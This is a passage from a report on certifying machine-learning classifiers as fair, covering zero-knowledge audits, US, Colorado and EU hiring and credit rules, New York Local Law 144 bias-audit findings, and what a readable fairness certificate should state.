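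In exchange for speed, the method limits the gap between average outputs, which are numbers between 0 and 1, rather than the gap between yes-or-no decisions. If every man had an output of 0.51 and every woman 0.49, the averages would differ by only 0.02, but a lender with a cut-off of 0.5 would approve every man and no woman. The proof also depends on the population summaries being accurate. Zhang and colleagues suggest taking them from published census statistics, which may not describe a lender's applicants. The company still has to show that each decision came from the certified network.

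### Independent and fresh audit data

A zero-knowledge proof about a dataset applies only to that dataset. A classifier that passes on audit data its developer already knew may be unfair or inaccurate on new data. Luck and colleagues therefore argue that a certificate should give a guarantee about the population from which the audit data come.

Their solution requires the company to commit to its classifier before the auditor draws the data, as in the insurance example. The audit data are then independent of both the classifier and its training data, so ordinary statistics can show how well the result generalizes to the rest of the population.

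For accuracy, suppose the auditor wants an error rate of at most t and allows a margin δ. The classifier passes if its error rate on n fresh records is at most t + δ. The auditor can then conclude that the true error rate is at most t + 2δ. The chance of accepting a classifier with a higher error rate, or of rejecting one that meets the original limit, is in each case at most

2e^(−2nδ²).

With a margin of 0.02, 10,000 records keep both chances below one in 1,000. A margin of 0.01 requires 40,000.

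A certificate for demographic parity needs more data because it compares two rates. For a margin of 0.02 and the same chance of error, Hoeffding's inequality gives a sample size of about 19,000 people from each group. If the permitted gap were 0.05, a classifier could pass with a measured gap of up to 0.07, and the certificate would guarantee a true gap of at most 0.09.

The auditor also needs fresh data for every new classifier, because the company may have learned about the old data during the previous audit. If the company retrained its classifier every month, the auditor would need 12 samples a year, or about 456,000 people. Collecting that many real records would be expensive. A population model could generate them cheaply, but any errors in the model would carry over into the records.

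Luck and colleagues reviewed nine published schemes for certifying accuracy, fairness or privacy and concluded that six did not fully protect against this problem. Some did not specify when the company would see the audit data. The review does not fault the cryptography itself, only what people may infer from the certificates. It rates FairProof and OATH more favourably than Confidential-PROFITT, because FairProof uses no audit dataset and OATH also checks real decisions. (Luck is also an author of the 2025 version of OATH.)

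*AudiFair* by Masserova, Kulkarni and colleagues (2026) describes a newer system that can certify a classifier entirely before deployment. The system generates the test data using cryptographic coin tossing, which lets two parties produce random numbers that neither can control. For 10,000 records with 10 features each and a model of 100 small trees, the company took 42 seconds to produce the proof and the auditor took 2 seconds to check it. Computing time is therefore likely to be a smaller obstacle than deciding which population the test data should represent.

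### Using what the auditor already knows

All these systems work only if the company agrees to produce proofs. Without proofs, an auditor can only submit test cases and has to judge whether the answers come from the model in use. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) studies how the auditor's own knowledge of the task can help with that judgment.

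In their method, the auditor collects a dataset with known correct answers and uses it to define what a plausible model would do:

plausible models = all models whose error on the auditor's data is below τ.

The auditor then checks whether the company's answers are fair and whether a plausible model could have produced them. For example, a lender has a strong interest in predicting repayment. If its answers were fair but predicted repayment hardly better than chance, the auditor would have reason to doubt that they came from the model the lender uses for its customers.

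Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove that this check offers no protection if the company knows what the auditor considers plausible, so the auditor must keep its dataset private. If the limit τ is strict, the auditor may suspect an honest company with a mediocre model, and if it is loose, the auditor will accept almost any answers. They also assume that an honest company's model always counts as plausible, which may not be true if the auditor's labels are wrong or describe different people.

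Prior knowledge can therefore give an auditor grounds for suspicion, but it cannot establish that the tested model is the one in use. A commitment with proofs for individual decisions can. However, an auditor can use prior knowledge with models of any size, and the company does not have to change its software.

### What a secret model leaves open

Cryptography can show that the certified model produced a decision, and it can establish the integrity of the calculations and records behind the certificate. It cannot correct an unsuitable population or an unsuitable definition of fairness. OATH, for instance, can certify a lender that uses different cut-offs for men and women, although that lender would fail an attribute-swap test.

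Secrecy makes the choice of property more important. If a company publishes its classifier, anyone can test it against other definitions of fairness, search for counterexamples or try a different population model. With a zero-knowledge proof, outsiders learn only whether the classifier has the property somebody chose to certify. The company could prove several properties of the same committed classifier, but someone would have to ask for them.

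## What regulators ask for and what a certificate would tell them

As of December 2026, US federal hiring rules and the rules of New York City, Colorado and the European Union call for measured selection rates, studies of job-relatedness, notices or technical documentation. None of them requires a company to prove mathematically that its classifier is fair, or lists such a proof as acceptable evidence. A company could still offer a certificate as supporting evidence, but an official would then have to work out what it means.

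### The four-fifths rule

The 0.8 threshold used in many verification experiments comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four US agencies adopted in 1978. Federal enforcement agencies generally regard a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact, the Guidelines' term for disparate impact. An employer that advances 50 of 100 men would meet the threshold if it advanced 40 of 100 women, but not if it advanced 39.

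The rule has limited legal weight. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) points out that Congress did not enact it and that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal employment discrimination law, has called it "merely a rule of thumb". Under the Guidelines, a gap within the rule's threshold can still count as adverse impact if it is significant both statistically and in practice, or if the employer discouraged some people from applying, while a gap beyond the threshold may not count if it involves only a few people. For example, an employer that selects 20% of 10,000 men and 17% of 10,000 women has a ratio of 0.85, but the difference of 300 people is very unlikely to be due to chance. A proof that the ratio exceeds 0.8 would therefore not settle even the first step of a case.

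The Guidelines also apply to the whole selection process, while a certificate usually covers one tool. If a résumé screen and an interview each have an impact ratio of 0.85 against the same group, the ratio for the process is 0.85 × 0.85, or about 0.72.

Once a process has an adverse impact, the employer has to validate it, for example by showing that test scores predict job performance. The Guidelines list between 19 and 34 "essential" items of documentation, depending on the type of validation study. A fairness verifier supplies hardly any of them, because they concern the job rather than the gap between groups.

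### Federal policy since April 2025

In April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which made it federal policy to end the use of disparate-impact liability as far as possible. That December, the Justice Department removed disparate-impact liability from its rules for organisations that receive federal money. The Education Department followed in July 2026, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026). Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases* reports that the Federal Trade Commission has stopped bringing disparate-impact cases.

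For hiring, the most important document is the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion of 9 June from the Justice Department office that advises the executive branch on the law. It concludes that the Guidelines are unconstitutional, because they allow liability without regard to an employer's likely intent and put pressure on employers to make decisions based on race. On its reading of the statute:

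- common hiring requirements are presumptively job-related, and an employer only has to show that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose
- the plaintiff has to show that this practice, and not some outside factor, caused the disparity
- the plaintiff has to prove that an equally effective alternative exists, and if its cost or effectiveness is reasonably debatable, the employer's own assessment stands.

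If courts adopted this reading, a proof that a classifier's impact ratio is below 0.8 would help a plaintiff much less. A proof about less discriminatory alternatives might help more. The solver that Gillis and colleagues used to search for less discriminatory lending models accepts only models whose error rates are no higher than the current one's. That condition comes close to "equally effective", though the employer could still dispute the cost.

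The opinion also creates a risk for companies that use verifiers. It treats a race-neutral change as intentional discrimination if the purpose of the change is to alter the racial balance. A company that retrained its classifier until the ratio between racial groups passed the test would have a record of that purpose. The certificate could then help a rejected applicant from another group sue the company. So far this is only an inference from the Office of Legal Counsel's reasoning, and no court has to follow the opinion.

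Title VII, the main employment discrimination law, has not changed. Congress wrote disparate-impact liability into it in 1991, and Constangy's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) advises employers to keep monitoring because that liability will survive even if the Guidelines do not. The opinion also does not address age discrimination, which a different statute covers.

The EEOC may soon rescind the Guidelines. The federal personnel office removed references to them from its own rules, effective 31 July, according to NT Lakis' *OPM removes Uniform Guidelines references from federal hiring regulations*. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the EEOC has sent its rescission plan to the White House for review. The federal agenda projected a final rule in November 2026, taking effect in January 2027, but the EEOC has apparently not issued it yet. National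 Law Review adds that, according to the EEOC, the rescission would not affect how other agencies use the Guidelines.

In July, the EEOC (2026) also proposed to stop collecting the reports in which employers break down their workforce by race and sex. New York City's law takes its race and sex categories from one of those reports, so it may soon refer to a discontinued form.

### New York City's Local Law 144

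New York City's Local Law 144 comes closest to requiring a fairness result. It covers automated tools that employers use for hiring and promotion in the city. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, an employer may use such a tool only if it has had a bias audit within the past year, information about the audit is public, and candidates have received notice. The department began enforcing the law on 5 July 2023.

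An independent auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race, and by the two combined. The ratios compare selection rates if the tool selects people, or the share of each group that scores above the median if it scores them. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool.

The auditor normally uses historical data from the tool's use, possibly pooled from several employers. If there isn't enough of it, the auditor may use "test data", which the law defines as any data that isn't historical. Data on people simulated from a population model seems to fit that definition. An auditor could therefore probably publish the selection rates from a run of VeriFair as a bias audit, but the law wouldn't require the employer to publish the population model used to produce them.

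### Colorado and the European Union

Colorado's 2024 AI Act would have given companies more reason to obtain certificates. It would have required them to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination by high-risk systems, and a company could have cited a proof as part of that care. But the state repealed the act before it took effect, and Governor Jared Polis signed its replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026. The new law eliminates the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination (DLA Piper, *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation*, 2026) and the annual impact assessments (ArentFox Schiff, *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*). It keeps duties on notice, records and human review, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation.

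The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by the AI company x.AI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The state's attorney general must adopt disclosure rules by the same date. Those rules could in principle address fairness results, but the statute no longer imposes a fairness duty that such results could satisfy.

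The EU's AI Act classifies systems for recruitment, education and credit assessment as high-risk. Article 10 requires their developers to use sufficiently representative data and to examine it for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination. The technical documentation must describe how the developer tested the system, including the metrics used to measure potentially discriminatory impacts. The act doesn't choose a definition of fairness or set a threshold. A developer could include a certificate in the documentation alongside ordinary test results. But developers of hiring and credit systems generally assess their own compliance, so an authority might see the certificate only if it asked for the documentation.

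These duties do not apply yet, because an amendment that came into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them, as National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports. They will apply to hiring, credit and other stand-alone systems from 2 December 2027, and to systems built into products from 2 August 2028. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that one aim was to give companies the technical standards before the duties begin. Whether a formal proof has any official use in Europe may depend on those standards, which are meant to turn the act's general wording into concrete procedures. The amendment also widens the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). That could help auditors, who often don't know which group people belong to.

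### What the published bias audits show

None of the studies or official reviews of these laws documents a case in which a formal fairness proof misled a regulator. Few such cases could have occurred, because no regulator asks for such a proof. The danger is therefore an inference, and the closest evidence for it is what happened with the simpler figures that New York requires.

*Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), the first study of the law, searched systematically for published audits and found only 13 different reports. These contained 386 impact ratios, 96% of them above 0.8. A fifth of the ratios had missing information, mostly for Indigenous groups. The small number of reports does not prove that employers broke the law, because employers themselves decide whether their tools are covered, as Consumer Reports' *New Research* also notes. The title *Null Compliance* refers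 to the fact that nobody outside can distinguish an employer that ignores the law from one to which it doesn't apply.

Gerchick and colleagues then collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. A team of six spent hundreds of hours searching, because the city apparently keeps no public list and some employers overwrite each year's audit with the next. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits, and only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies had published one. In 53% of the audits, at least one ratio was below 0.8. All of these low ratios came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex combined.

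The two results may describe similar records, even though they sound contradictory. In the first study, about 15 of the 386 ratios (4%) were low, or roughly one per report. An employer could truthfully say that 96% of its ratios pass while a critic points to a failure in the same audit.

Missing data made many of the ratios unreliable. In 83% of the audits, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants and left them out. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter. If a group has *s* selected people among *a* known applicants, and *x* applicants have no recorded group, the group's selection rate lies between

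s / (a + x) and (s + x) / (a + x).

The lower limit assumes that all the unknown applicants belong to the group and were rejected, and the upper limit assumes that they all belong to it and were selected. For the employer that advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, 25 unknown applicants mean that the women's rate could be anywhere from 0.32 to 0.52. If the men's rate stays at 0.50, the impact ratio lies between 0.64 and 1.04.

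With these limits, 70% of the ratios in audits that disclosed the missing numbers could have been below 0.8. That is a worst case, since the applicants whose group is unknown are unlikely to all belong to the same one. If they were distributed like the known applicants, 28% of the ratios could have been below 0.8.

A correct audit can also hide a disparity, because the law compares the shares of each group that score above the median, even if the employer uses a different cut-off. Suppose equal numbers of men and women apply, and their scores follow bell curves of the same width, but the men's average is a fifth of a standard deviation higher. About 54% of the men and 46% of the women score above the median, so the published ratio is 0.85. If the employer interviews only the top 10% of applicants, it interviews 11.7% of the men and 8.3% of the women, a ratio of 0.70.

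Some audits had little connection with the employer's applicants. About 16% of the reports used test data, and for another 9% the researchers could not tell what kind of data the auditor had used. One audit used applicant scores produced by a random number generator. Several reports on tools from the vendor HireVue appeared to give the same results for different employers. The law allows auditors to pool data, but readers usually could not tell how much came from the employer that posted the audit.

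Vendors and auditors nevertheless drew broad conclusions. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured that its screening features "are not influenced by any biases", although the published version of the audit did not give the number of applicants in each group. A dashboard based only on test data showed every result in green. One auditor said that tools had "passed" even when most of the applicants had no recorded race or sex. None of its published audits reported a failure. News outlets told readers that companies would have to prove that their software was not sexist or racist, which the law has never required.

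Officials did not correct much of this. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that in December 2025 the New York State Comptroller called the city's enforcement of the law "ineffective". According to a technology vendor's summary, *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, the city had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the state's auditors found at least 17. The city had received two complaints. Only three of the auditors' 12 test calls to complain about a hiring tool reached the right place. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt of DCI Consulting Group, reports that the city has promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations. DCI itself carries out audits under the law.

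This evidence is limited. Overstated claims don't show that a regulator was deceived, and the city may have missed problems because it made little effort to look. The published audits are unlikely to be typical, since an employer with bad results can decide that its tool is not covered. But if vendors can turn an incomplete table of ratios into a general claim of fairness, they could do so even more easily with a mathematical proof, which few officials could check.

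### "This model is proved fair"

A company with a certificate would probably summarise it as "this model is proved fair". The table compares that claim with what each kind of proof establishes.

| Kind of proof | What it establishes | Mistaken conclusion it invites |
|---|---|---|
| Exact bounds (FairSquare) | the impact ratio is above a threshold in one population model | the ratio is above the threshold among the company's applicants |
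| Sampling (VeriFair) | the same, apart from a small chance of sampling error | the chance that the classifier is unfair is one in ten billion |
| Boolean logic (Justicia) | the gap between the most and least favoured of the listed groups is within a limit, if the features have the assumed probabilities | no group of any kind is worse off |
| Attribute-swap proof (Fairify) | within the range examined, changing only the protected attribute never changes a decision | the classifier uses no proxies |
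| Worst case over nearby populations | the gap is within a limit for every population up to a set distance from the data | the classifier will stay fair whatever happens |
| Zero-knowledge proof | a secret but fixed classifier has the stated property on the audit data | independent experts have found nothing wrong with the classifier |
| Proof that a model is the least discriminatory | no model of one type has a smaller disparity on one dataset at the same error rates | no less discriminatory model exists |

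In each row, the mistaken conclusion drops a condition from the proof. People easily overlook this because they expect a statement described as "proved" to hold without exception.

An official could also take the sentence to mean that the company has obeyed the law, although no law described here treats a certificate as a defence. If certificates became common, officials might suspect companies without one. That would often be unjustified, since the verifier may have timed out. To avoid suspicion, a company might replace an accurate model with a worse one that is easier to verify.

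### The case for explicit certificates

Supporters of verification can reply that these mistakes are easier to make with an ordinary audit. The New York audits rest on assumptions too, but readers have to guess them. Gerchick and colleagues could not find the date the employer first used the tool in 86% of the audits, or the jobs it was used for in 62%. Many audits gave no version number, so when a ratio changed from one year to the next, outsiders could not tell whether the vendor had changed the tool or only the data had changed. More than half of the audits contained a ratio above 1, which is impossible under the law's definition, because auditors had chosen the comparison group in different ways.

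A verifier will not run until someone gives it a formula for the property, a threshold, a definition of each group and a complete population model. A population model for the audit with random scores would define every applicant's score as a random number, regardless of race or sex. Any reader could then see that equal results were bound to follow and revealed nothing about the tool.

Explicit assumptions also let people test their objections. An official who thinks a population model understates the difference between two groups can change that number and rerun the verifier. With an ordinary audit, the official would have to ask the employer for the underlying records. This would help most if a public body supplied the population model, as Albarghouthi and colleagues proposed.

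This argument seems right about what a certificate contains, but it assumes that somebody publishes the whole certificate and somebody else reads it. Local Law 144 requires employers to publish only a summary of each audit, and companies would have the same reasons to summarise a certificate. A population model with dozens of features is also harder to judge than a list of missing dates, and the official who receives it may not understand it even if every detail is explicit. The benefit therefore depends on a rule about what the summary must include.

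### What a readable certificate would state

FairSquare certified the revised hiring rule, which gives more weight to experience. A complete certificate for that rule might contain the following entries.

| Item | Entry for the revised hiring rule |
|---|---|
| Definition | demographic parity, as the minority's selection rate divided by the majority's |
| Threshold and result | above 0.9; the ratio is 0.95, with selection rates of 82% and 87% |
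| Groups | one minority, about 16% of the population, compared with everyone else |
| Population and date | three features with assumed distributions, invented for illustration; no date |
| Main assumption | minority applicants' colleges rank 5 places lower on average; the rule fails if the gap exceeds about 9 |
| Model identity | hire if 5 × experience − college rank > −5, or if the college is in the top five |
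| Error probability | none from sampling, because the bounds are exact |
| Not examined | job performance, error rates, other groups, who applies, recruiters' later decisions, alternative rules |

The certificate is correct, but nobody who read the fourth row would use it to defend a real employer. The second row would show that the rule hires most people in both groups.

A certificate for a real classifier would need more detail in some entries. It should give the fairness definition as a formula, because even the impact ratio was calculated in different ways in New York. It should give the selection rate for every group, including any small groups that the verifier left out, and the reason for omitting them. For equalized odds or predictive parity, it should give the error rates or predictive values and explain how the company established the true outcomes.

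The population entry should give the source of the data, the collection dates, the number of records and the share of records with no group listed. It should also identify the people as applicants, employees or members of the general public. For a proof of individual fairness, it should instead give the range of inputs and any constraints that exclude people from that range.

The company could identify the model by publishing a cryptographic commitment to the classifier, together with its version number and cut-off. A name such as "Candidate Screener" is not enough, because the vendor may update the product every month and each employer may choose its own cut-off. If the company certified only a rounded or simplified version of the classifier, it should disclose that in the certificate.

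A certificate should state the error probability together with the kind of error it covers, as in "one in ten billion, for random sampling from the population model only", because "one in ten billion" alone is much easier to misread. It should also list any runs in which the verifier timed out on other properties or the company tried other population models. Otherwise a company could keep trying until it obtained a pass and report only the most favourable run.

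The list of what the verifier did not examine is the hardest entry to standardise, because it has no natural end. A regulator could set a minimum list for each kind of decision. For hiring, the list might include job-relatedness, the other common definitions of fairness, proxies, the rest of the selection process and the people who never applied. The company would have to mark each item as examined or not examined.

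A certificate also needs an expiry date. New York's one-year limit is a reasonable maximum, but the certificate should lapse sooner if the company retrains the classifier, changes the cut-off or starts recruiting from a different pool of applicants.
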